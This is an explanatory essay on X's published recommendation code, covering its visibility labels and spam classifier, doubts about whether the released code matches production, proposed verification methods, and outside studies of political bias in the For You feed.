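The August release published the rules of the visibility system, which can allow a post, put it behind a warning that the viewer can tap through, or drop it. The system has one set of rules for posts by accounts the viewer follows and a stricter set for posts by other accounts. codepointer, in *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, found the same division in code from earlier in 2026, when the rules were in an outside service. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, following an author removes 26 checks.

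Many of these checks make sense only as a compromise. The label "Spam High Recall", for example, can keep a post from people who don't follow its author. Recall is the share of actual spam that a classifier catches, and raising it usually means flagging more legitimate posts. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 posts are spam. A cautious classifier might catch 60 of them and wrongly flag 5 other posts, while a high-recall classifier might catch 95 and wrongly flag 200. About two thirds of the posts with the high-recall label would then be legitimate. X can tolerate that mistake with a stranger's post, which the viewer will hardly miss, but not with a post from someone she chose to follow.

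X acknowledges such mistakes on its help page. It tries to keep out of recommendations anything its automated systems flag as possibly breaking the rules, even if nobody has reviewed it and it "may have been identified in error". It also excludes hacked material without journalistic context, posts promoting weapons or regulated substances, and accounts that recently broke the rules. Excluded posts remain on the author's profile and available to followers.

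Antipov found a long list of labels in the released code. One, FOR_EMERGENCY_USE_ONLY, puts a post behind a warning and keeps it out of the home feed. Another, FOSNR_CIVIC_INTEGRITY, can limit a post to its author's own page. The release also contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections. This filter removes certain posts from recommendations and treats such posts differently when they come from followed accounts.

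The rules run in order and stop at the first one that drops a post. This saves computing time but makes a drop harder to explain. If a post has labels for both spam and a malicious link, the system may record only the label it checked first. If the post's author successfully appeals against that label, the other may still keep the post from reaching strangers. Dropping a post can also remove other people's replies to it from the feed.

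X also published much of the process that assigns one label, for coordinated spam in replies. Onyx Digital Intelligence describes it in *Demoted, but not labelled*:

1. The system skips a reply if the author of the original post has fewer than 1,000 followers, if the thread is less than two levels deep, or if the replying account has a high reputation or a grey badge.
2. A language model reads the thread and lists the posts that look like coordinated spam.
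3. Fixed rules throw out the finding unless it includes the newest reply and at least one other post. They also throw it out if the original author has already replied to the newest reply's author in that thread.
4. For each post that remains, the system sets a reply-ranking score of zero and applies a label called RiskyHighVizReply, which can limit how far the post spreads.

Onyx Digital Intelligence's *Excluded to reduce gameability* calls it "the right way round" for a language model to propose candidates and fixed code to decide. But the code can only reject what the model proposes, so the model's criteria still determine which posts are at risk.

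In step 4, if the post's author has a high reputation or a grey badge, the system does not apply the label but still writes the score of zero. The check in step 1 stops most such cases, but it covers only the newest reply, so an exempt account higher up the thread can still lose its score. A separate process for ranking replies has no such check. A government account could therefore have a reply demoted without receiving a label, and only X knows how often this happens.

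### What X still withholds

The release does not include the prompts for these classifiers. A comment in the code gives the reason as "to reduce gameability of the system". Some of the instructions are still public, because the code builds the message containing the thread and marks the original post as one the model should never flag.

*What's missing*, the anonymous guide to the release, also reports that some rule files are absent and that several severity cutoffs appear as 9.99. If severity runs from 0 to 1, as such scores usually do, no post could reach 9.99 and the rules with that cutoff would never apply. The real cutoffs must be lower, but a reader cannot tell what they are.

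Labels can also apply to only some viewers. Each label has fields for particular countries and users, an expiry date and an experiment. Onyx Digital Intelligence could not establish whether X fills in these fields for reply spam. Someone with a complete list of a post's labels would still need the values of these fields to know which viewers the labels affected.

The risk of gaming is a fair reason to keep the exact prompts and cutoffs secret, but a weaker reason to withhold a plain definition of each label and its error rate. Bekavac and Mayer ask for accuracy figures for each type of annotation, which would show users how far to trust a label without helping spammers much.

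### A post that a follower sees and a stranger does not

Suppose an author posts a photo on X. A follower sees it in her For You feed, but a stranger with similar interests does not. The August 2026 code allows at least these causes:

| Possible cause | Data that would confirm it |
|---|---|
| The out-of-network search never retrieved the photo for the stranger | The list of candidates for his request |
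| It was too old for the source that searches on his behalf (sources can have different age limits) | The time of the request and that source's limit |
| He had muted a word in it, or the system had a record of his seeing it | His mute list and his record of seen posts |
| His feed came from stored candidates that the system had gathered before the photo went up | The time and contents of the cache |
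| It scored too low for him | His predictions, the coefficients and the scores of the competing posts |
| It had a label that matters only under the stricter rules | The photo's labels and the rule that dropped it |
| A label or election rule applied in his country | The label's country field and his location |
| An experiment withheld it from him | The share of posts withheld and the group that he and the photo fell into |

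The experiment is unlikely, because the default share is zero. The stranger can check his own mute list, and the author may be able to check the labels, but checking anything else requires data from X.

Antipov thinks the separate rules explain well why some authors keep getting reactions from followers while new viewers suddenly disappear. The rules fit that pattern, but low scores fit it too, because a post loses a quarter of its score when the viewer does not follow the account that posted it. An unlabelled post can therefore do well with followers and badly with everyone else.

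An author who could see how many non-followers received each post might suspect a label if that number fell to zero. A label that applies to every viewer removes a photo from all non-followers' feeds, whereas predictions differ from person to person, so a mediocre photo without a label should still reach a few non-followers. But the number would also be close to zero for a photo that the search hardly ever retrieved.

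More than one cause can also apply at once. Suppose the photo scores 0.147 for the follower. With identical predictions, it scores 0.110 for the stranger after the out-of-network reduction, but it needs at least 0.120 to be among his top 50 candidates. The photo also has a high-recall spam label. If only the label were removed, the score would still be too low. If only the reduction were removed, the photo would make the top 50, but the stricter rules would then drop it because of the label. Both would have to be removed for the photo to reach him, and if the author downloaded her labels, she would learn only about the spam label.

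## Whether the published code is the code that runs

All the causes in that table come from the code X published in August 2026, and X's servers may be running something else. Suppose the author learns that her photo has a spam label, and finds the rule that keeps such posts from strangers. She could still be wrong about why the stranger didn't see it. X's production system may never have contained that rule, may have dropped it since August, or may still contain it but have it turned off. Ruling out one of these possibilities usually leaves the others open.

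### Different code

People outside X cannot confirm that the published code is the code X runs just by reading it. Bekavac and Mayer make this point about code releases in general. A contributor to X's fact-checking programme gave the same warning in an August 2024 note on a post, which Birdwatch Archive preserves. Onyx Digital Intelligence read the August 2026 release and could not verify that it matched production. It said nobody outside X could verify this without the production weights.

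The published copy is separate from the one X's engineers work on. X mentions tools to "sync changes to our internal repository" in the README of its older repository, *the algorithm*. Many companies work this way, but it means somebody chooses what to copy. PPC Land (2026) reports that X called its January 2026 code "representative" of the internal model apart from "specific scaling optimizations", and treats this as an admission that the two differ. The admission is small, since such optimisations usually make a system faster without changing what it computes. X also released the January code as a single commit with no development history, so outsiders could not compare dated changes in the code with changes X had announced.

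The May release has a similar gap. xAI's README, *x algorithm* (2026), says the new script combines retrieval and ranking as production does. But Onyx Digital Intelligence found that, according to the documentation, the production model has more layers and wider embeddings than the published one. The documentation doesn't specify how many more or how much wider. The code for detecting coordinated spam refers to a model from the Gemma family but calls it through an interface that many servers offer, so a reader can't tell which model is used in production.

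Still, the published code is unlikely to be entirely fake. Messing, writing for NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics in 2023, found no sign that the published parts were inauthentic. The release also contained the tag for Musk's tweets, which anyone faking the code to make Twitter look good would have removed. Leaving code out is much easier than inventing a recommender. If Twitter had withheld a separate file containing a boost for Musk, the code it published would still have been genuine.

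### Switches and experiments

An exact copy of the code could still behave differently in production, because much of X's code asks for a setting before it acts. In the September 2025 release, one such step amounts to this:

if EnableGrokAnnotations is on for this viewer, attach Grok's annotations

The code sets the default to "off". A configuration service can replace the default with another value while the system runs, and engineers can change that value without editing the code.

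They can also give different people different values. In an experiment, a company typically runs each user's ID through a formula that assigns the user to one of, say, 100 groups. It might then raise the reply coefficient from 5 to 20 for groups 1 to 5 and keep it at 5 for the rest. A post with a 0.02 probability of a reply would score 0.30 higher for viewers in those five groups. Two friends with the same history could get different feeds for weeks without knowing that an experiment was the reason.

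The defaults in the 2025 release are poor evidence of the settings X used in production. All 30 ranking coefficients default to 0.0, so X must have been using other values. The Grok layer is off by default, but this is likewise weak evidence that it was off in production, especially since Musk had announced four months earlier that a version of Grok would take over the algorithm.

The permitted ranges do not narrow down the coefficients' values much either. According to Bekavac and Mayer, 22 of the 30 coefficients can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so the code does not determine whether predicting one of those 22 actions raises or lowers a post's score. The release also defines two multipliers for creators' posts, which default to a neutral 1 but can range from 0 to 100. If the live feed uses them, X could remove a creator's advantage, multiply it or reduce the post's score to zero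 without changing the code.

Settings may also depend on the viewer. The 2025 code passes the viewer's Premium status to the configuration system that sets the ranking parameters. X could therefore rank posts differently for people who pay, but the release does not show whether it did. Bekavac and Mayer say a researcher would need the production values of any setting tied to Premium, and the history of experiments on it, to find out.

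The working coefficients that Antipov found in the August 2026 release reduce this uncertainty, but they are a copy that the anonymous guide *What's missing* dates to 12 August, the day before the release. A viewer in an experiment that day may have had different values, and a viewer in October almost certainly did, given how often Mick has seen one of the coefficients change.

### How old the releases are

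| Promise | What X did |
|---|---|
| March 2023: the repository will reflect substantial improvements to an algorithm that changes every 24 to 48 hours | Substantive updates in July 2023 and September 2025 |
| January 2026: a new release every four weeks, with notes for developers | Releases on 15 May and 13 August, then more frequent updates |
| July 2026: the entire codebase, with outside reviewers to check it | A release in August covering For You and the systems around it |

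Bekavac and Mayer found that X updated its 2023 code twice, about 26 months apart. Several reports are therefore too harsh about this older repository. Hutchinson wrote in July 2026 that X had never updated it, and It's FOSS's *X (Formerly Twitter) is Possibly Going Open Source* (2026) says that the promised update never came. The mistake is understandable given the long gap. If the algorithm really changed every day or two, it changed roughly 400 to 800 times between the two updates.

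Some of these changes were large. In December 2024, Musk announced an overhaul with ten times as many parameters in one of the recommender's models and three times as much computing for training. The public repository still held code from July 2023, so someone investigating a post from that winter would have had the wrong version even if the July code had exactly matched what X was running when it was published.

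X did better in 2026 but missed its own four-week schedule. The May release came more than 16 weeks after the January one, and the August release almost 13 weeks after that. On schedule, X would have published seven updates by 13 August instead of two. Its updates since then have come much closer to the promised pace.

Bekavac and Mayer propose versioning releases in step with production so that auditors can date their findings. A reader could then look up which version was running when a post appeared, but would also need the settings in force at the time, which change more often than the code.

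### Code that no longer runs

A new release can also contain old code. The September 2025 update built For You around a single top-level pipeline (a configured sequence of steps), but it removed only 3,195 lines and left three pipelines from 2023 in the repository. Bekavac and Mayer count 36 settings that these leftover files read but the release does not define. All 36 have names and default values in the July 2023 version.

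A reader who did not know this could wrongly conclude that X is hiding 36 production values, when the new feed doesn't use those settings. This would add 36 false gaps to the audit's 13 real ones. The reader could also wrongly conclude that the old mechanisms still operate. The leftovers include filters against competitors' accounts and web addresses, 17 coefficients from the 2023 ranker, and the exemption that helped subscribers' posts reach strangers. Someone could easily find the filters and wrongly report that X buries links to its rivals. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have made such errors themselves if they hadn't checked which code the feed can reach.

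Code that For You no longer uses may still serve another part of X. One recommendation service from 2023 puts posts by paying users first by default, and the released code for push notifications still calls it. Paying users' posts might therefore get an advantage in notifications from code that the feed does not use. Bekavac and Mayer suggest that X publish a list of the pipelines each product uses, and mark or delete the rest.

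### The promised outside review

In a post on 15 July 2026, quoted in The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026), Musk promised to "invite third party reviewers to examine the system that is running" and confirm that it was the open-source code. On 25 July he said that all the code would be open and subject to third-party audit in August. ITHome's *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026), carried by the Chinese portal iFeng, noted the same day that X had not named any auditors or explained how the audit would work.

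X released the code in August, but apparently no audit accompanied it. X's statement on the release, quoted by Social Media Today, covers the code and the new tool for checking labels but doesn't mention reviewers. As of early December 2026, X does not appear to have named a reviewer, described a method or published a result.

This may be a delay rather than a broken promise. It's FOSS calls Musk's record on open-source promises mixed. His company xAI open-sourced Grok-1 six days after he announced the release in 2024, but by mid-July 2026 it had not open-sourced Grok 3, which he had promised for about February.

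If the review happens, its scope will matter as much as its result. Musk promised confirmation that the published code is running, but reviewers of the September 2025 release could have truthfully confirmed that without looking at any coefficients. A useful review would also have to cover the settings, the learned weights and the lists that X keeps elsewhere.

The audits of X that European law already requires are a reason to ask who will set the scope of an outside review, because a reviewer can follow the rules and still leave out the most contested questions. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* reports that X replaced its first auditor, FTI, with BDO for the second round. BDO followed guidance from an audit-industry group and withheld judgement on obligations where the European Commission was already investigating X.

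### Inspection on site

The simplest way to check for a match is to let reviewers into the company. They could proceed as follows:

1. They choose the servers and the time themselves, without warning.
2. They take a hash of each running program. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the input does. They then compare it with the hash of a program they have built from the public code.
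3. They export the settings in force for every experiment group.
4. They rerun a sample of recent feed requests through their own build, using the stored inputs, settings and model, and compare the results with the feeds X served.

Of the methods here, only this one could address different code, old code and other settings together. The fourth step would also catch a component missing from the public release if it affected one of the sampled feeds. But the result would hold only for the servers inspected and the day of the visit. X would have to repeat the inspection as its system changed, and everyone else would have to trust the reviewers.

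### Reproducible builds and attestation

Hardware can replace some of that trust. The method requires a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source code gets a byte-for-byte identical program. Ordinary builds often differ because the compiler adds details such as the time or a folder name. With a reproducible build, any outsider can calculate the hash that the genuine program should have.

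The other half of the verification is attestation. Certain processors can measure the program a server loads and sign its hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. If the signed hash matches the one outsiders calculated, the server loaded the published program. This check can run continuously, without anyone visiting the server.

Outsiders could not have done this with the older repository, because it lacks the top-level file needed to build the whole system. X said in the README that it planned to add a more complete build system. Attestation would also have to cover dozens of services, since one unverified service could return altered predictions to a verified one. A matching hash covers only what the processor measured, so if the settings arrive from a configuration service after the program starts, the hash is the same whether the Grok filters are on or off. X could have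 the hardware sign the settings and learned weights too, but users would still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and know that their own feeds came from the servers being checked.

### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography offers a way to check a model that the company keeps secret. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll and colleagues proposed that organisations commit to a decision rule before using it and later prove that they followed it. For a ranking model, the company first publishes a commitment:

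c = H(w, s)

Here H is a hash function, w is the set of learned weights, and s is a secret random number. Outsiders cannot work out the weights from c, and the company cannot later find different weights that give the same c.

After the model scores a post, the company produces a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The statement would be:

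The company knows a w and an s such that H(w, s) = c and M(w, x) = p.

M is the published model design, x the input data and p the predicted probability. Anyone with c, x and p can check the proof without seeing the weights. If x is private, the company can commit to x as well and prove the same statement without revealing it. Kroll and colleagues would also have the company commit to the source of any random draws, so that it could not repeat a draw until it liked the result.

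In 2023, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed this approach for Twitter, which had published its ranker's design but not the learned weights. Twitter could have kept the weights secret and still proved that a tweet's score came from the model it had committed to. Keeping the weights secret would also address much of the privacy objection to releasing the model.

The obstacle to proving cryptographically which model ran is that producing the proof takes far more computing than running the model. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang reported proving one run of a language model with 13 billion learned weights in under 15 minutes. X has not said how large its production ranker is, and proofs for a smaller model would take less computing. But even if a proof took a hundredth of those 15 minutes, each run would need nine seconds of computing, on a service that builds feeds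 for hundreds of millions of people.

X could therefore prove only a sample. That would be enough to catch widespread cheating, as long as X had recorded its scores beforehand and somebody else chose the sample. If X used a different model for 1 per cent of feeds, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). It would probably miss a special rule that affected only a few people.

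A valid proof also does not show that the inputs were fair or accurate. If Grok wrongly labelled the author's photo as spam, the proof would show only that the committed model had processed that label correctly. The viewer could check some inputs, such as her own likes, but not other people's behaviour. The model might also be biased, because a commitment to its weights only prevents the company from changing them unnoticed.

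A proof of one post's score also would not explain why that post appeared in the feed. Suppose X proved that a football clip scored 0.147 for a viewer. She would also need proofs of the competing posts' scores, and some assurance that X had not left a stronger candidate off the list. Even then she would know only that the clip ranked above the other candidates. To learn whether it ranked first because of what she watched last night, someone would have to run the committed model again without that viewing history. X could prove the result of the second run too, but someone would first have to decide which fact to change.

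## What audits of the feed show that the code cannot

Researchers can also study X's recommender by collecting the feeds it produces. They don't need to know whether the published code matches the code X runs, because the feeds come from the live system. Bekavac and Mayer write that most research on platform algorithms works this way, and that it can show what a system does but not why.

### How researchers collect feeds

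Some researchers open accounts, known as sock puppets, and record what X shows each one. They choose whom each account follows and what it reacts to, so they can attribute a consistent difference between the feeds of two groups of accounts to those choices. But artificial accounts may not behave like people, and *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality* (2024), an audit of X with recruited users, warns that findings from sock puppets may not hold for real users.

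A newer approach is meant to make the accounts more lifelike. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), an AI model plays a person with a set character, reads each tweet, and decides whether to follow the author, read the replies, like the tweet or ignore it. Its instructions require it to react to at least one tweet in five, so the researchers still partly determine how active the account is.

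Other researchers ask volunteers to install a browser extension that copies their feeds. These feeds reflect real users' histories, but people who agree to share their feeds may differ from people who refuse. To measure what the ranking changes, researchers usually compare each volunteer's ranked feed with a chronological feed of posts from the accounts the volunteer follows. *Auditing the audits* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2024) points out that a chronological feed has its own bias towards accounts that post often.

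In a randomised experiment, researchers randomly assign people to different feeds and compare the groups afterwards. The groups should otherwise be alike, so this design can also measure how a feed affects people's opinions. On X, outsiders can switch people between the feeds that X offers, or reorder posts in the browser after X has chosen them, but they cannot change one of the recommender's coefficients on its own.

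Bluesky gives researchers more control. For an experiment there in the eight weeks around the 2024 US election, researchers wrote the feed algorithms themselves, so they knew exactly how the feeds differed (Northwestern University, 2026). Ranking by engagement exposed people to more contentious posts than a chronological feed did.

### Anger in the ranked feed

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, a month before Twitter released any code. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking picked for each person, and the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in mixed order.

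The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. After reading the ranked tweets, participants felt slightly worse about those opponents, and they did not prefer the political tweets the ranking picked.

Nobody could have worked out these numbers from the code Twitter published the following month. A reader could see from the formula that replies counted heavily, and might guess that angry tweets attract replies, but the size of the effect depends on what people post and how others react.

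The study does not identify which part of the ranking favoured angry tweets. Twitter's formula combined about ten predictions that spring, and any of them could have contributed. The results also cover only the top ten tweets shown to paid survey participants who used Chrome.

Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets they had collected by how much participants said they wanted to see each one. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan, though it may have reinforced people's existing views.

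### Effects that outlast the feed

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested whether X's ranked feed changes what people think in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Between July and September 2023, they randomly assigned American X users to either the ranked For You feed or the chronological Following feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. In total, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

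Among participants who had used the chronological feed before the experiment, those who switched to For You gave more conservative answers than those who stayed. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The experiment found no effect on party allegiance or on hostility between the parties.

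Participants who switched from For You to the chronological feed did not measurably change their political views. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because For You changes whom people follow. People who switched to For You were more likely to follow conservative activists, and users who later turn it off still follow the accounts they added. The researchers also checked what participants' chronological feeds would have contained after the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to For You than for people who had stayed on the chronological feed.

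Even in a chronological feed, a ranking model can influence which posts appear. A viewer sees a post there because she follows its author, but she may follow him because For You recommended him last summer. The code for the chronological feed would not reveal this, because it takes her list of follows as an input.

The difference between switching the algorithm on and switching it off might instead arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study differed from other users in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much control they want over what they see. The results for switching it on also come from only about 1,200 people, and the researchers mostly had to rely on participants' reports of which feed they had used.

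Among the first 100 posts, conservative posts made up 17.1 per cent in For You and 14.6 per cent in the chronological feed. Posts from news organisations made up 11.3 per cent in For You and 26.7 per cent in the chronological feed. The average For You post had nearly five times as many likes as the average chronological one.

The experiment switched the whole recommender on or off, so these differences cannot be traced to a particular part. The 2023 code boosted subscribers' posts, and that rule alone could have produced some of the shift if conservative activists subscribed more often than newspapers did. A researcher could test this by comparing similar posts from subscribers and non-subscribers. The formula's large coefficient for replies and the search for out-of-network posts are other possible causes.

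An average also does not explain any single post. Suppose a viewer's first 100 posts in For You include 17 conservative ones. She can check which of them also appear in her Following feed, but she cannot learn from the study whether a post from an account she doesn't follow reached her because of something that favours conservative posts generally or because she liked a similar one yesterday. She may see fewer conservative posts than she would without the ranking, since an average can rise while some people's numbers fall.

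### Two findings from autumn 2024

In *Auditing Political Exposure Bias*, Ye, Luceri and Ferrara (2024) ran 120 sock-puppet accounts from 2 October to 19 November 2024 and collected 9.79 million tweets from their For You feeds. Thirty accounts followed left-leaning media and Democrats, thirty followed right-leaning media and Republicans, thirty a balanced mix, and thirty nobody. None of the accounts liked, replied to or clicked on anything.

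The researchers gave tweets near the top of a feed more weight, because people are more likely to see them. For a feed of 500 tweets, the weight of the tweet at rank r was

1.009 × e^(−0.0120r)

so a tweet in 100th place counted for about 30 per cent as much as the first. They based this curve on viewing patterns on TikTok and YouTube, so it may not fit X exactly.

X mostly recommended like-minded accounts to the partisan sock puppets. By the study's measure, accounts that the recommender favoured on left-leaning feeds got on average 37 per cent more exposure there than on balanced feeds. The figure for right-leaning feeds was 30 per cent. The sock puppets that followed nobody saw more from right-leaning accounts than from left-leaning ones. Among the 20 authors X recommended to them most, right-leaning ones received 30 per cent of the exposure and left-leaning ones 13 per cent.

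For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues collected the For You and Following feeds of 715 American users in September and October 2024 and compared the values expressed in the posts with the users' own. For You was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them. In an article carried by Stuff, the researchers report that X tended to amplify posts about tradition, rules and public safety, and to demote posts about caring for people or protecting nature.

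The two results are compatible because one study measured the political side of the author and the other measured the values in the post. Their subjects also behaved differently. Epstein and colleagues found that people often reply to posts they object to, and that replies seem to influence the feed more than likes do. Replies made up just 6.8 per cent of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The sock puppets never replied, so they could not have set off this process, and X had little information about them except whom they followed.

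Epstein and colleagues did not change how anyone behaved, so their evidence about replies is indirect. Someone who argues with a post probably also lingers on it, and the recommender could have learned from the time spent instead of the reply. But two other sources make the researchers' case much stronger than the feeds could alone. In the published formula, a reply's coefficient was far larger than a like's, and Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, said that predicted replies had been driving ragebait.

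They do not explain why the mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The article in Stuff attributes the difference to Democrats objecting more strongly to the posts they reply to. Epstein was less certain, telling 404 Media that there might simply be more right-wing content on X.

| Study | Period | Newest public code at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Milli and colleagues | February 2023 | None |
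| Gauthier and colleagues | July to September 2023 | March 2023 release, updated in July |
| Epstein and colleagues | September and October 2024 | July 2023 update |
| Ye and colleagues | October and November 2024 | July 2023 update |

All four studies predate the system that X published in 2026, and X raised the reply coefficient for friends' posts in July of that year, so the studies' numbers may not describe the current feed. The user habits they recorded, such as arguing with posts people dislike, have probably changed less than the algorithm.

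### Rebuilding the recommender from its code

Some researchers have combined the published design with their own data. In *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, Pan Li and Shuang Gao simulated the 2023 scoring stage and found that changing the coefficients did little to reduce the exposure of low-credibility posts. They had to find substitutes for much of what Twitter withheld.

| Part of the system | Twitter in 2023 | Li and Gao's version |
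|---|---|---|
| Type of ranking model | A neural network called MaskNet | The same type |
| Learned weights | Unpublished | Trained on tweets about the 2024 US election |
| Inputs | Several thousand, including the viewer's history | 18, about the author, the tweet and the time of day |
| Predictions | About ten actions | Replies, retweets, likes and quotes |
| Coefficients | Published, but none for quotes | Published values, plus an assumed 2.0 for quotes |
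| How a score becomes an audience | Depends on each viewer's other candidates | In proportion to the score, up to 50,000 exposures |

The replacement model has no inputs about the viewer, so for a given post it predicts the same probability of a like for everyone. Researchers can use it to study how a kind of post spreads, but not to explain why a particular person saw a particular post.

In the simulation, a tweet with the median score gets about 101 exposures and one with twice that score gets about 202 (see the last row of the table). On X, doubling a post's score does not reliably double its reach. Li and Gao checked the simulation's proportional exposure against the view counts of real tweets. The simulation gave low-credibility tweets 22.1 per cent of the exposure, close to the 20.6 per cent they received on X. But the most-seen tenth of tweets received 82.5 per cent in the simulation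 and 98.1 per cent on X, so the simulation understates how much attention goes to a few posts.

The model also leaves out the predictions with negative coefficients, such as reports and mutes. If people report low-credibility posts more often, Twitter's real formula gave those posts a penalty that the simulation omits. The election tweets date from May to November 2024, when the newest public code was about a year old, so Li and Gao had to assume that the 2023 design was still in use.

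Li and Gao could change one part of their model and hold everything else fixed, which no outside audit of X can do. They tried 2,083 sets of coefficients, and 74.3 per cent of them widened the gap in exposure between low- and high-credibility posts. X's August 2026 coefficients produced no statistically significant change in the gap. Li and Gao applied those coefficients to their own model and its four predictions, so they did not test the 2026 feed itself.

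Bouchaud and Ramaciotti built a model that takes the viewer into account. Volunteers donated records of 16.7 million tweets that Twitter had shown them, including which ones they liked or retweeted. The researchers trained models to predict both actions and, following Twitter's published design, added the two probabilities to score each tweet. They weighted the two actions equally, although Twitter's coefficients were 0.5 for likes and 1 for retweets. Bouchaud's related article, *Skewed perspectives* (2024), found that ranking by predicted engagement favours posts similar to those a user has already engaged with.

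The researchers then simulated feeds for 6,363 French accounts in March 2023 and audited them as if they were real. They knew the ranking contained no rule about politics, but it showed tweets by far-right members of parliament 69.6 per cent more often than a chronological feed did. The pattern differed when they grouped users by their own politics. Far-left users saw 42.2 per cent more tweets from Communist members and 30.8 per cent fewer from the centrist party LREM.

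An audit can therefore find that a feed favours one side even if nobody wrote a rule to favour it. This makes it hard to infer X's intentions from its feeds, but it does not make the findings of Gauthier and colleagues wrong. They also found that the conservative share of political posts rose for Democrats, from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent. But the simulation similarly showed far-left users more tweets from some far-right politicians. Its researchers attribute this to a shared hostility to elites.

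The simulation also raises doubts about sock puppets that follow very few accounts. Three quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, whereas Ye and colleagues' partisan sock puppets followed 14. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti stress that their models do not replicate Twitter's recommender, so these results are better treated as warnings about method than as estimates of what X does.

### The jump in engagement with Musk's posts

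On 13 July 2024, a gunman shot at Donald Trump during a rally, and Elon Musk endorsed Trump the same day. In *A computational analysis of potential algorithmic bias on platform X* (2024), digital media researchers Graham and Andrejevic reported that engagement with Musk's posts jumped around that date and stayed high.

Researchers compared Elon Musk's posts from 1 January to 25 October 2024 with those of other prominent accounts, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The X algorithm rewarded Elon Musk and Republicans*. The Independent puts the sample at more than 56,000 posts. Graham reports that Musk's views rose by 138 per cent, retweets by 238 per cent and likes by 186 per cent, far more than for the other accounts. Right-leaning accounts also gained more visibility than progressive ones.

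Many people read this as proof that Musk had rigged the feed. The researchers themselves wrote only that the pattern "may indicate an algorithmic shift", and Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* called the findings preliminary. At least four explanations fit:

- X boosted Musk's posts in particular. Platformer had reported such a boost in February 2023, so this is not far-fetched.
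- X changed a setting for everyone, and accounts like Musk's gained the most. The study's abstract, which Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election* reproduces, describes a change that affected all the accounts examined.
- People reacted differently to Musk once he had joined the campaign. If more of them liked his posts, the ranking model would have predicted more likes from similar viewers and shown them his posts, without anyone at X changing anything.
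- The audience itself changed. *Did the Musk Takeover Boost Contentious Actors on Twitter?* (2022) found a similar rise in engagement with contentious accounts after Musk bought the company. It attributed the rise to an influx of sympathetic users, but could not separate out any boost from the algorithm.

If views of Musk's posts rose by 138 per cent and retweets by 238 per cent, as reported, retweets per view rose by about 42 per cent (3.38 divided by 2.38). Likes per view rose by about 20 per cent. A boost that only showed his posts to more people, including less interested ones, would probably have lowered both rates. His viewers had therefore probably become keener or his posts more engaging, so a boost is unlikely to be the whole explanation. It could still be part of it, especially if X had aimed the extra views at people who already agreed with him.

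Neither the published code nor the sock puppet audit shows whether Musk's posts got a boost. The newest public version of the code was a year old by then, and a setting stored elsewhere could have contained a boost. Ye and colleagues began collecting in October, so they had no feeds from before the jump. They found that Musk's posts were less prominent on left-leaning feeds than on balanced ones, but a boost for all viewers would have raised his exposure on both, so this comparison could easily have missed it.

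Feeds donated by users from before and after 13 July would help more. If Musk's posts had climbed by the same factor overnight for every kind of viewer, a deliberate boost would be the most likely cause. If they had climbed mainly for people who had started liking political posts, the model's ordinary predictions would explain most of the jump. X could answer the question directly from its record of the settings its staff changed that week.

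## What users are told and what a full explanation would contain

Hutchinson reports that when X published its code in August 2026, it said it wanted people to be able to find out for themselves whether it was limiting their reach, whether its system was fair and why they saw particular content. Under the Hood, the tool X released the same day, addresses the question about reach. X offers viewers little explanation of why they saw particular content beyond a general description of the feed.

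### A monthly file for authors

Under the Hood is a page where people can see which labels may have limited the visibility of their account or posts. X first tested it with a small group, limited to accounts that were at least a year old and had at least ten posts in the previous month. Begeek's *Les shadowbans de X deviennent plus visibles, sans vraiment devenir plus clairs* (2026) criticized the test for giving testers only monthly totals, in a raw data file.

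Roboin Blog's *I tried X's official shadowban checker* (2026) reproduces one such file, for July 2026. The account had posted 383 times, and two of those posts (0.52 per cent) had the high-recall spam label. The file describes the label's effect as "Post hidden from recommendations to non-followers." The account itself had no labels. The blogger could not tell which two posts had been labelled, and both were at least a month old when he got access at the end of August.

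In September, X extended the tool to cover cases where local law had reduced a post's visibility, according to Washenko's *X now tells users when local laws have reduced their posts' visibility* (2026). On 30 October, it began to list individual posts, but only when fewer than 5 per cent of the account's posts in that period had the relevant label, according to popculturenews' *X now lets users see which posts were shadowbanned* (2026).

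The two posts in the July file would now be on the list. But someone who posts 20 times a month will never see a labelled post listed, because a single post is 5 per cent of that month's posts. An author whose posts often get labels also sees only the total, although she has the most reason to want details. X may have set the limit to stop spammers from working out what triggers a label, but it also keeps honest people who post less often from finding out.

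The file covers labels but not scores, so it would show nothing for a reply that X had demoted without a label. Onyx Digital Intelligence, which found that the August code allows such demotions, had not seen a real file and promised a correction if the files turned out to include scores. The file that Roboin Blog published does not include them.

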